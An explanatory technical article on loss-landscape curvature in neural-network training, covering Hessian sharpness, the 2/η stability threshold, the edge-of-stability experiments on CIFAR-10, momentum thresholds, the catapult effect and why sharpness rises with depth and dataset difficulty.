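# Sharpness, the edge of stability and river valleys in neural-network training

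## Curvature, learning rates and when gradient descent becomes unstable

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. If we picture the loss as height in a landscape where each point is one setting of those numbers, training is a walk downhill. The landscape curves steeply in a few directions and is almost level in nearly all the others. The steepest curvature is called the sharpness, and it limits how long a step can be before it overshoots. Experiments since 2018 have found that sharpness tends to rise during training until the step size is close to that limit, a regime known as the edge of stability. Other experiments suggest that most of the lasting progress happens along the level directions, as along a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Both findings bear on practical questions, such as how to choose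 the step size for a large language model and whether flatter solutions do better on new data.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule as the parts of a deep learning system. The architecture is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output. Its adjustable numbers, called parameters, can be written as a vector w. Their number ranges from thousands in small research networks to billions in large language models. The objective is the training loss L(w), the average over the dataset of a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. Two common penalties in this literature are mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the output and the correct answer, and cross-entropy,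 which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct answer.

The gradient ∇L(w) holds the slope of the loss along each parameter and points in the direction of fastest increase. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The factor η is the learning rate, also called the step size. A full-batch step uses the gradient over the whole dataset. A mini-batch step uses a small random sample, which takes much less computation but gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. Training with mini-batch steps is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that almost nobody trains networks with full-batch steps. The full-batch case is still the natural place to start because it has no sampling noise, so if the loss goes up after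 a step, the step itself is the cause.

### The Hessian and sharpness

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and the second derivatives describe how quickly that slope changes as we move. A loss with n parameters has n × n second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. This matrix has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along that eigenvector. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upward like a bowl, zero means no curvature, and a negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward, as on the crest of a ridge. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss.

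Writing the matrix out is hopeless at any realistic size. A network with 460,000 parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with more than 200 billion entries. Researchers get around this by computing only the product of the Hessian H with a chosen vector v. One way is to take the gradient at two nearby points and divide the difference by the distance:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

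Repeated products of this kind are enough to find the largest eigenvalues and estimate how the rest are distributed. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied the method to language models of up to about 120 billion parameters. Each product took roughly as much compute as two ordinary gradient computations.

### Where the number 2/η comes from

Take a loss with a single parameter, f(x) = ½ax² + bx + c, with positive curvature a. Its minimum lies at x* = −b/a, and its slope at x is a(x − x*). Putting that slope into the update rule gives

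x(t+1) − x* = (1 − ηa)(x(t) − x*)

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηa. When ηa is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. When ηa = 1, x reaches the minimum in one step. When ηa is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so x alternates between sides of the minimum while getting closer to it. When ηa exceeds 2, the factor is below −1, and each step takes x further from the minimum. Gradient descent therefore diverges when the curvature a exceeds the stability threshold, 2/η.

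With many parameters, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, as long as the loss is exactly quadratic. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The table shows how an error that starts at size 1 changes in each direction.

| Learning rate | Threshold 2/η | Factor, curvature 20 | Factor, curvature 1 | Error size after 10 steps, curvature 20 | Error size after 10 steps, curvature 1 |
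|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 6.2 | 0.31 |

At a learning rate of 0.09, the error shrinks in both the flat and the steep direction. At 0.11, it shrinks slightly faster in the flat direction but grows in the steep one, so the run diverges.

Gradient descent has to use the same learning rate in both directions. On its own, the flat direction would be stable at any rate below 2, and a rate of 1 would reach its minimum in a single step. But the steep direction is unstable above 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, the flat error takes about 25 steps to fall tenfold. If the flat curvature were 0.001 instead of 1, that would take more than 25,000 steps.

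The loss can also fall for a while even when the step size is too large for gradient descent to converge. Suppose we run the example with a step size of 0.11, starting with an error of 1 in the flat direction and only 0.001 in the steep one. The loss falls for 17 steps because the shrinking error in the flat direction lowers it more than the growing oscillation in the steep direction raises it. Then the loss rises, and by step 30 it is higher than at the start.

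The threshold 2/η applies to plain gradient descent. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, changes the threshold. Cohen and colleagues give it as (2 + 2β)/η for the standard (Polyak) form, or 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9. Optimizers that give each parameter its own step size need a different measure of curvature.

### Schedules move the threshold

In practice the learning rate η changes during a run, which also changes the stability threshold 2/η. Halving η doubles the threshold. Most schedules start with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), warmup stabilizes early training and allows a higher peak learning rate.

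Two schedules dominate what comes after. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. In its simplest form, with T steps remaining after warmup and a peak of η_max, the rate at step t is

η(t) = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt/T))

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) notes that language-model runs often stop lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak. The stability threshold is then ten times higher at the end of the run than when the learning rate was at its peak. A drawback of the cosine schedule is that its formula includes the run length T, so whoever trains the model must choose T in advance. Training past the end of the schedule gives a worse model than a cosine run planned for the full length.

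The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) avoids this. It holds the learning rate at its peak for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end, so the length of training doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes WSD as the new standard for large-scale pretraining and gives typical lengths of 1–5% of all steps for the warmup and 10–20% for the final decay. The constant phase often lasts weeks or even months, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Cosine schedules are still used: *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses WSD for every pretraining run but cosine for every run of fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task.

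### The descent lemma and the belief built on it

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the calculation above does not apply to it directly. Optimization theory bridges the gap with the descent lemma. Suppose that the curvature of the loss never exceeds some bound B, in any direction, anywhere along the way. (Textbooks write the bound as L and call the property L-smoothness.) A step against the gradient then has two effects. The slope lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η, and the curvature can give back an amount proportional to η² at most. In symbols, each step lowers the loss by at least

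η (1 − ηB/2) ‖∇L‖²

This is positive whenever η is below 2/B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this condition as the linear decrease dominating the quadratic error. Since the loss cannot go below zero, the gradients must eventually become small. This is a modest guarantee for a neural network, because a small gradient does not show that the loss has reached its lowest possible value.

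The lemma encouraged the view that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, call the part of parameter space where this holds the stable region, and describe the traditional picture as one in which gradient descent never leaves it. On this view, if the current sharpness is λ, the learning rate must not exceed 2/λ, and the best choice without further information is 1/λ. Researchers could attribute upward jumps in the loss to mini-batch noise, and many analyses assumed that the loss would fall smoothly in full-batch training.

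Gradient descent does not necessarily diverge when sharpness exceeds 2/η. The descent lemma guarantees that the loss decreases when curvature is low enough, but it doesn't cover what happens when curvature is high. The argument that high curvature causes divergence comes from the quadratic, whose curvature is the same everywhere. On a real loss, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a growing oscillation may carry them to a flatter region before training diverges. Whether sharpness stays below 2/η has to be measured, and in full-batch experiments it rises to that threshold and hovers there.

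### The spectrum of a trained network

Like the two-direction example, real networks have very different curvature in different directions. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun computed exact Hessians of small networks and found a large group of eigenvalues at or near zero, now called the bulk, and a few large, separate ones. In a follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues trained small classifiers on synthetic data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes. The number of large eigenvalues exactly matched the number of classes. Adding parameters enlarged the bulk but changed the large eigenvalues little.

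These networks had only thousands of parameters, and Vardan Papyan, in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), doubted that one could assume the same of networks thousands of times larger. The broad pattern did hold in larger networks. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019), estimated full spectra for image classifiers, most of them with over ten million parameters. In a ResNet-32, a network with about 460,000 parameters, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero for nearly all of training, leaving fewer than 50 that were not. The number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes less reliably. The large eigenvalues stood out far less in networks with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales internal signals using the statistics of each mini-batch.

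The bulk matters to the loss because, although each eigenvalue in it is tiny, there are very many of them. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalization, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. Training has to make progress in those directions, but it is slowest there when the steepest direction caps the learning rate.

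Nobody has fully explained the pattern. Sagun and colleagues pointed to surplus parameters. They argued that near the end of training, a network with one output, M parameters and N examples should have at least M − N eigenvalues close to zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, objects that the bulk persists even when examples far outnumber parameters, where M − N is negative and the bound is uninformative. Arjevani instead traces the groups of eigenvalues to a nearby, highly symmetric version of the problem, whose symmetry the real network slightly breaks. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks.

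Some eigenvalues are negative, and along those directions the factor 1 − ηa is greater than 1 at any learning rate. On a quadratic, the parameters therefore drift away without oscillating, and the loss falls. Ghorbani and colleagues saw large negative eigenvalues at the start of training vanish within the first 400 steps. At the end of training, negative curvature was minor on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, but on the much larger ImageNet it was nearly as great in total as positive curvature (0.434 against 0.449, again adding absolute values). They explain the difference by saying that a network can drive its error to zero on a small dataset but not on ImageNet. Granziol and Juarev also report very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, but their estimate uses ten iterations and text that may differ from the model's training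 data, and they call the plot only indicative.

A valley is usually drawn with steep walls on either side of a gently sloping floor, and the optimizer bounces between the walls as it moves along the floor. This drawing has one steep direction and one flat one, but a real network has perhaps a few dozen steep directions and millions or billions of nearly flat ones, some of which curve downward. The Hessian's eigenvectors also turn as the parameters move. The formal definition of a river, from later work on language models, has to account for all of this.

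## Full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR-10: sharpness rises, then settles

Cohen and colleagues tested whether sharpness stays below 2/η by training networks with full-batch gradient descent and measuring the largest Hessian eigenvalue during training. Their main example is a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and about 657,000 parameters. Each hidden unit applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to its input. The training set is the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10, few enough to make full-batch steps practical. Training stops once the network classifies 99% of these images correctly.

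### Below the threshold, sharpness keeps rising

The first run used a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at 600. Cohen and colleagues chose this rate so that sharpness would never reach the threshold. With squared-error loss, sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for the rest of training. They call this rise progressive sharpening. Since the run was stable throughout, the rise can't be a side effect of oscillation.

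The rise also doesn't depend on the learning rate, at least in this network. To compare runs, Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against "time", meaning the number of steps multiplied by η. A hundred steps at η = 0.01 and fifty steps at η = 0.02 both come to time 1. Plotted this way, the sharpness curves for different learning rates coincide until each reaches its own threshold. Until then, all the runs follow gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. A larger learning rate moves the network along this path faster, but it also lowers the threshold, so training leaves the path earlier.

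A small Transformer (the architecture behind most language models), however, departed from gradient flow at the very beginning of training. So did some networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Sharpness still rose to about 2/η in these networks. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises during training.

### At the threshold, oscillation without divergence

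The second run used the same network with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Cohen and colleagues paused training when sharpness reached 200, recorded the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and then tracked the parameters' position along it. The position swung from side to side, a little further each time, as it does on a quadratic loss when the learning rate is too large. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly. After about 215 steps they were large enough to make the loss spike.

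In the real network, the loss then came back down, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. Over the next several hundred steps it continued to fall, with frequent short rises, while sharpness stopped climbing and hovered at 200 or just above it. This is the edge of stability, where sharpness stays near 2/η while the loss goes up and down in the short run but falls in the long run. The same thing happened over a range of learning rates, with sharpness settling at a different level for each. With squared error, sharpness settled just above 2/η. The gap was somewhat larger with cross-entropy, and Cohen and colleagues could not identify why.

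Curvature can reach the limit of 2/η in more than one direction at once. Under squared error, each of the six largest eigenvalues rose past 2/η and levelled off just above it. Under cross-entropy, some of the smaller ones among the six levelled off below 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how far the real loss departs from a quadratic. At six points during training, they replaced the loss with the quadratic that has the same value, gradient and Hessian at the current parameters, and ran gradient descent on it. From the three points before the edge of stability, the quadratic and real losses stayed almost identical. From the three later points, the quadratic loss quickly diverged while the real loss kept falling, so changes in the real loss's curvature must be preventing divergence.

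### Cutting the learning rate

Sharpness may have plateaued because the network had no sharper regions left to enter, in which case its closeness to 2/η would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the learning rate may have been holding it down.

To separate the two, Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the network was at the edge of stability, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. This raised the threshold from 200 to 300 and changed nothing else. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when the network was back at the edge of stability, at the new threshold. If it had been unable to rise any further, it would have stayed at 200. They repeated the experiment with a convolutional network and with cross-entropy loss, cutting the learning rate at several points in training, and sharpness resumed its rise each time.

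A constraint in optimization is active when the solution sits at the limit and would go past it if the limit were relaxed. Cutting the learning rate η relaxes the limit on sharpness by raising 2/η. Cohen and colleagues conclude that gradient descent with a fixed η acts as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η, although the algorithm includes no such constraint. The experiment shows that the learning rate sets the level where sharpness settles, but it doesn't show how training keeps sharpness there.

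When a learning-rate schedule lowers η, we should expect a full-batch run to move into sharper regions, provided it was already at the edge of stability and the network still tends to sharpen.

### What it costs to stay stable

A small enough learning rate avoids this by keeping sharpness below the threshold, but training is slower. With cross-entropy loss, the main network took 3,700 steps to train at such a rate, compared with 1,000 at a larger rate where training entered the edge of stability.

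Keeping the learning rate low enough for stability slows training much more for standard image classifiers trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cohen and colleagues first followed gradient flow numerically, to see how far sharpness would rise if step size didn't limit it. In a VGG-11, a convolutional network, with batch normalization, sharpness rose from 6.38 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout training, the learning rate must therefore be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. Gradient flow needed about 15 units of time to finish training, so gradient descent at that rate would need at least 16,600 steps. At η = 0.16, where the sharpness threshold is only 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

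For two other networks, gradient flow was too slow to run to completion, so the comparison covers only the first part of training.

| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness under gradient flow | Training accuracy reached | Steps at the largest stable rate | Steps at a larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with batch normalization | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | 99% | about 16,600 | 329 (η = 0.16) |
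| VGG-11 without it | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% | about 9,900 | 355 (η = 0.16) |
| ResNet-32 with batch normalization | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | about 26,900 | 99 (η = 2.0) |

The sharpness figures are estimates from 5,000 of the images, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. Cohen and colleagues argue that the edge of stability is the normal condition for these networks at any practical learning rate.

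They also tried the textbook advice to set the learning rate to 1/λ, where λ is the sharpness, remeasured at every step. On the main network, this rule did worse than a fixed rate of 1/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at the start. The rule shrinks the steps as sharpness rises. The fixed rate soon becomes unstable and often raises the loss, but it still makes more progress overall because its steps are larger. This comparison uses a single network, so it is better evidence against treating the rule as optimal than for any particular replacement.

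### Exceptions

Cohen and colleagues found the same overall pattern in eleven small architectures under both losses, in networks with batch normalization, and in a Transformer trained for 15,000 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. There are several exceptions, mostly in how much sharpness rises before reaching the threshold.

Sharpness sometimes falls at the start of training. The dip is usually slight, but in one convolutional network with batch normalization and squared error, sharpness dropped steeply and never recovered. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small tanh network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates, using mini-batches of 4,096 images, large enough for training to behave much like the full-batch case. At low learning rates, sharpness first fell and later rose, and the curves for all ten optimizers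 nearly coincided once the rates were put on a common scale. The dip therefore seems to come from the network and the data, as the later rise does. At high learning rates, sharpness settled below its initial value, so there was no progressive sharpening. This is expected when 2/η is lower than the starting sharpness, because sharpness then has to fall for training to settle.

Under cross-entropy, sharpness usually falls again near the end of training. The Hessian is approximately an average over training examples, and each example contributes the product of two factors. One is how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters, and the other is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that output. With two classes, the second factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It equals 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.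 Once the network classifies most examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by making the outputs more confident, for example by scaling up the last layer's weights, and this shrinks the second factor. With squared error, the second factor is constant, so sharpness doesn't fall in this way. Cohen and colleagues checked this explanation on a network that distinguishes aeroplanes from cars. When they left the second factor out of the calculation, the largest eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training.

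Sharpening is also weaker in shallow networks, on small datasets and on easy tasks. To vary the difficulty, Cohen and colleagues fitted a network with one hidden layer to 20 points on a polynomial curve. Under gradient flow, sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. When sharpness barely rises, a stable learning rate may be reasonable.

Width has a similar effect, though it depends on how the weights are scaled. Cohen and colleagues varied the width of a tanh network from 32 to 1,024 units and found less sharpening in wider networks. Theory predicts this under the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterization, a scaling for which the Hessian stops changing as width goes to infinity. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compared this scaling with µP, which keeps the network's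 internal features changing at any width. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, sharpness again shrank with width under the NTK scaling, but under µP it rose to nearly the same level, close to 2/η, at every width. So the weak sharpening of wide networks is not a reason to expect large models to avoid the edge of stability.

In ReLU networks, the plateau sometimes begins slightly below 2/η, possibly because the kinks make a quadratic a poor local approximation of the loss. With batch normalization and very small learning rates, measuring sharpness only at the iterates can miss the threshold, because sharpness there can level off below 2/η even when it reaches 2/η along the line between consecutive iterates.

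All the results on where sharpness settles are for full-batch training. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness stays lower with small mini-batches and doesn't always settle at a fixed value. They also state that they claim no connection between sharpness and generalisation (performance on new data), and their experiments were not designed to test for one.

### Momentum changes the level

If the stability threshold really sets the plateau, then an optimizer with a different threshold should settle at a different sharpness. Momentum offers a clean test because its threshold on a quadratic is easy to derive. Let x(t) be the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature a. With Polyak momentum,

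x(t+1) = (1 + β − ηa) x(t) − β x(t−1)

At the boundary between shrinking and growing oscillations, x flips sign at every step and keeps its size. Putting the values 1, −1, 1 into the equation gives 1 = −(1 + β − ηa) − β, and therefore a = (2 + 2β)/η. Nesterov momentum differs in computing the gradient at the point to which the momentum alone would carry the parameters. The same substitution then gives

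a = (2 + 2β) / (η(1 + 2β))

At η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the sharpness thresholds are 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov, against 200 for plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rose to the predicted level in four architectures and under both losses, then stayed just above it or oscillated around it. This is a strong test because the formulas have no adjustable constants and predict that Polyak momentum raises the plateau while Nesterov momentum lowers it.

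Published thresholds can look inconsistent because papers define momentum differently. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the Polyak threshold as (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β), which is ten times the value above when β = 0.9. That paper defines momentum as a moving average, so each new gradient enters with weight 1 − β. Its learning rate η therefore has the same effect as η(1 − β) in the definition above, and the two formulas agree. The effect of momentum also depends on batch size. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) recovered both full-batch thresholds with large mini-batches, but found that with small ones momentum leads to flatter regions than plain SGD does.

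### What earlier experiments had seen

Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) had already described the oscillation in *A Walk with SGD*, but not the level at which sharpness settles. They trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and computed the loss at ten points between each pair of consecutive positions. After about step 15, the loss fell and then rose between one position and the next, and successive gradients soon pointed in almost opposite directions. They concluded that gradient descent was bouncing between the walls of a valley while the floor beneath it steadily fell.

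Wu, Ma and E, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018), found sharpness close to 2/η, but they measured it only at the end of training. They trained a small VGG on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. At learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the final sharpness was 198.9, 39.8 and 19.8, where 2/η is 200, 40 and 20. This surprised them, because stability requires only that sharpness not exceed 2/η, and they suggested that sharp minima might simply be more common than flat ones. Progressive sharpening explains this better, because sharpness climbs until it reaches the limit. It also explains the one result that did not fit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the final sharpness at η = 0.01 was only 53.5, as one would expect if the task was too easy to push sharpness up to 200.

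Cohen and colleagues also credit Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues, who had seen sharpness rise and peak in mini-batch training. In 2020, Jastrzębski's group conjectured what amounts to the edge of stability for the full-batch case, though they had not run any full-batch experiments.

### The catapult effect

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied training that starts unstable, with η above 2/λ₀. Gradient descent on a quadratic would then diverge. In their networks, the loss rose sharply for a few steps while the curvature fell, and training converged once the curvature was below 2/η. They named this the catapult effect.

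They could also derive it exactly in a tiny model. The parameters are two vectors u and v with n entries each, the output is f = u·v/√n, and the single training example has the correct answer 0, so the loss is f²/2. The curvature measure is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which equals the sharpness when f = 0. One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities as follows:

f(t+1) = (1 − ηλ(t) + η²f(t)²/n) f(t)

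λ(t+1) = λ(t) + (ηf(t)²/n)(ηλ(t) − 4)

When n is large and f is small, λ barely changes, and f grows if ηλ is above 2. The last factor in the second equation is negative as long as ηλ is below 4, so once f is large, it lowers λ. With n = 1,000, f = 1, λ = 2 and η = 1.5, the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps. By the sixth step, λ has dropped to 0.56, below the threshold of 1.33, and the loss is falling toward zero. If ηλ starts above 4, a large f raises λ instead, and the run diverges.

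The model therefore has three ranges of learning rate. Below 2/λ₀, training converges with almost constant curvature; between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, it catapults; and above 4/λ₀, it fails. Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three ranges in real networks trained with squared error, including a large residual network on CIFAR-10. With ReLU units, however, the upper limit was nearer 12/λ₀. The initial rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps.

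A catapult happens only once in this model because λ never rises again. Litman (2026) notes in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* that in networks with progressive sharpening, a large learning rate can first drive sharpness down, and the progressive sharpening then brings it back up to 2/η. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the edge of stability could be an endless series of very small catapults, in which sharpness gradually rises above the threshold and the resulting oscillation pushes it back down.

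## Why sharpness rises: networks small enough to solve

In the catapult model, curvature can't rise in any run that converges. The single training example has a target of 0, so shrinking the weights is one way to fit it. With a nonzero target, small weights have to grow, and curvature grows with them.

### Two weights and one target

Suppose a network's output is the product uv of two weights, and the correct answer is a positive number y. The loss is ½(uv − y)². Its Hessian has v² and u² on the diagonal and 2uv − y in the other two places. If u and v start out equal and small, gradient descent keeps them equal, because the loss has the same slope along both. The eigenvalues are then 3u² − y along the direction (1, 1), in which the weights move, and y − u² along (1, −1). For y = 4, they change as follows:

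| Output u² | Loss | Curvature along (1, 1) | Curvature along (1, −1) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

For general y, sharpness falls from about y to y/2 and then rises to 2y. It starts rising when a quarter of the initial loss remains, and exceeds its starting value only once less than a ninth remains.

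Sharpness rises at the end because the output's slope with respect to each weight equals the other weight. Near the start both weights are tiny, so nudging one hardly changes the output. At the solution both equal √y, so the same nudge changes the output, and hence the loss, much more.

### The part of the Hessian that grows

For squared error averaged over N examples (with the factor ½), the Hessian is a sum of two parts:

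H = (1/N) Σ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the output on example i and yᵢ is the correct answer. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton part, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters and has no negative eigenvalues. The second sum, the residual part, multiplies the outputs' second derivatives by the errors, so it shrinks to zero as the network fits its data.

In the two-weight example, the Gauss-Newton part contributes 2u² along (1, 1) and nothing along (1, −1). The residual part contributes u² − y along (1, 1) and y − u² along (1, −1). The initial sharpness comes almost entirely from the residual part, so it falls as the error shrinks. From the turning point on, sharpness rises by 1.5y. The Gauss-Newton part grows by y, and the residual part adds the other 0.5y because its contribution along (1, 1) is negative and rises to zero as the error disappears.

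Larger networks show a similar pattern. According to *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026), if the data meet a simplifying assumption, the top Gauss-Newton eigenvalue in a two-layer linear network is the sum of the squared spectral norms of its two weight matrices. This sum approximates sharpness increasingly well as training goes on.

### Depth

With D equal weights multiplied together, each has to reach y^(1/D). The sharpness at the solution is the sum of D squared slopes:

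D · y^(2(D−1)/D)

For y = 4, this gives a sharpness of 8 at depth 2, about 19 at depth 3 and 32 at depth 4. Products of depth 3 or more also start flatter, with a sharpness close to 0, because the residual part contains a product of small weights.

Equal weights give the flattest solution. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives the same formula for deep linear networks, with the largest singular value of the target matrix in place of y. If H parallel pathways jointly produce the output, the sharpness is multiplied by H^(2/D−1). Four pathways would reduce the sharpness at depth 4 from 32 to 16 but leave it at 8 at depth 2.

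The solutions of a deep linear network thus have a minimum sharpness, which depends on the problem and the architecture. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) calculate this minimum for any number of inputs and outputs, measuring sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. They point out that whether sharpness rises or falls during training depends partly on where training starts. A run that starts below the minimum must sharpen to fit the data, whichever optimizer is used.

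### Dataset difficulty

To find out how the data affects sharpening, Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, studied a linear network with one neuron per layer. Its output is (x·u)v₁v₂…v_(D−1), where x is the input, u is a vector of weights and each v is a single weight. They define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of inputs and dᵢ is the component of the labels along the i-th singular vector. Q is also the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a plain linear model fits the labels exactly. It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary.

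Suppose that all layers start with weights of equal size and that gradient flow reaches zero loss. Yoo and colleagues prove that the final sharpness then lies between two bounds, both of the form

(1/N) [σ₁² Q^((D−1)/D) + (D−1) A Q^(−1/D)]

with A = d₁² in the lower bound and A = Σdᵢ² in the upper. For a single example with input 1 and answer y, the two bounds coincide and reduce to the formula for a product of D weights. On real images the first term dwarfs the second. With 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and D = 2, it averages 5,243, against 0.15 for the second term of the upper bound. They therefore use the first term alone as their prediction:

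| Images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 283 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,111 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 9,876 | 16,391 |

The factor σ₁²/N is about 780 in every row, so the growth with dataset size comes almost entirely from Q. Depth raises the prediction when Q is above 1 and lowers it when Q is below 1. Yoo and colleagues saw the same reversal in trained networks, some with tanh units, when they reduced the dataset from 300 images to 100.

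They also trained wider networks from ordinary, unbalanced initial weights, each on 50 random two-class subsets. The correlation between predicted and measured final sharpness was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on 300 CIFAR-10 images and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on 100 photographs of house numbers. The predicted values did not match the measured ones exactly, so the formula is better at ranking datasets than at predicting the sharpness itself. These are also small two-class problems that a linear model can fit. A linear model with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs generally can't fit tens of thousands of labels, and Q then covers only the part of the labels that the linear model can fit.

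σ₁ belongs to the direction in which the inputs vary most, whether or not the labels depend on that direction. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect with two inputs, a large one, x₁, that is irrelevant to the label and a small one, x₂, that determines it. The network computes α(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂), so the weight α multiplies both. As training fits x₂, it increases α, which also makes the output more sensitive to β₁. The sharpness stays between λ₁α² and 1.12λ₁α², where λ₁ is the variance of x₁. The input x₁ is modelled on features such as background colour in CIFAR-10, which is a strong signal but a poor predictor of the class.

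Liu and colleagues prove that sharpness rises past 2/η in this network and then drops back, and they bound it along the whole path of gradient descent. But their proof requires specially chosen initial weights and a limit on the size of β₁. Sharpness in the proof also starts above 1.1/η, more than halfway to the threshold, so the proof doesn't cover most of the climb seen in real networks.

### Batch size and width

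Yoo and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size on sharpness to the balance between layers. At depth 2, let C = ‖u‖² − v², counting only the part of u that affects the outputs on the training data. Gradient flow keeps C fixed. In their experiments, full-batch steps raised C very slightly and small mini-batches raised it much more, especially at large learning rates. A higher C means a smaller v at the solution, which makes the solution flatter because nearly all the curvature on image data is σ₁²v²/N. Their theorem covers the change in C over a single step, so it makes weaker sharpening with small batches plausible but doesn't prove it.

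Mini-batches can also push training toward sharper solutions. Xu and colleagues find that when label noise is stronger in some outputs than in others, SGD drifts toward solutions sharper than fitting the data requires. In their experiment, the drift stopped when they switched to full batches. When the noise is equal in all outputs, SGD instead ends up at the flattest solution. This is compatible with the result of Yoo and colleagues, whose model has only one output.

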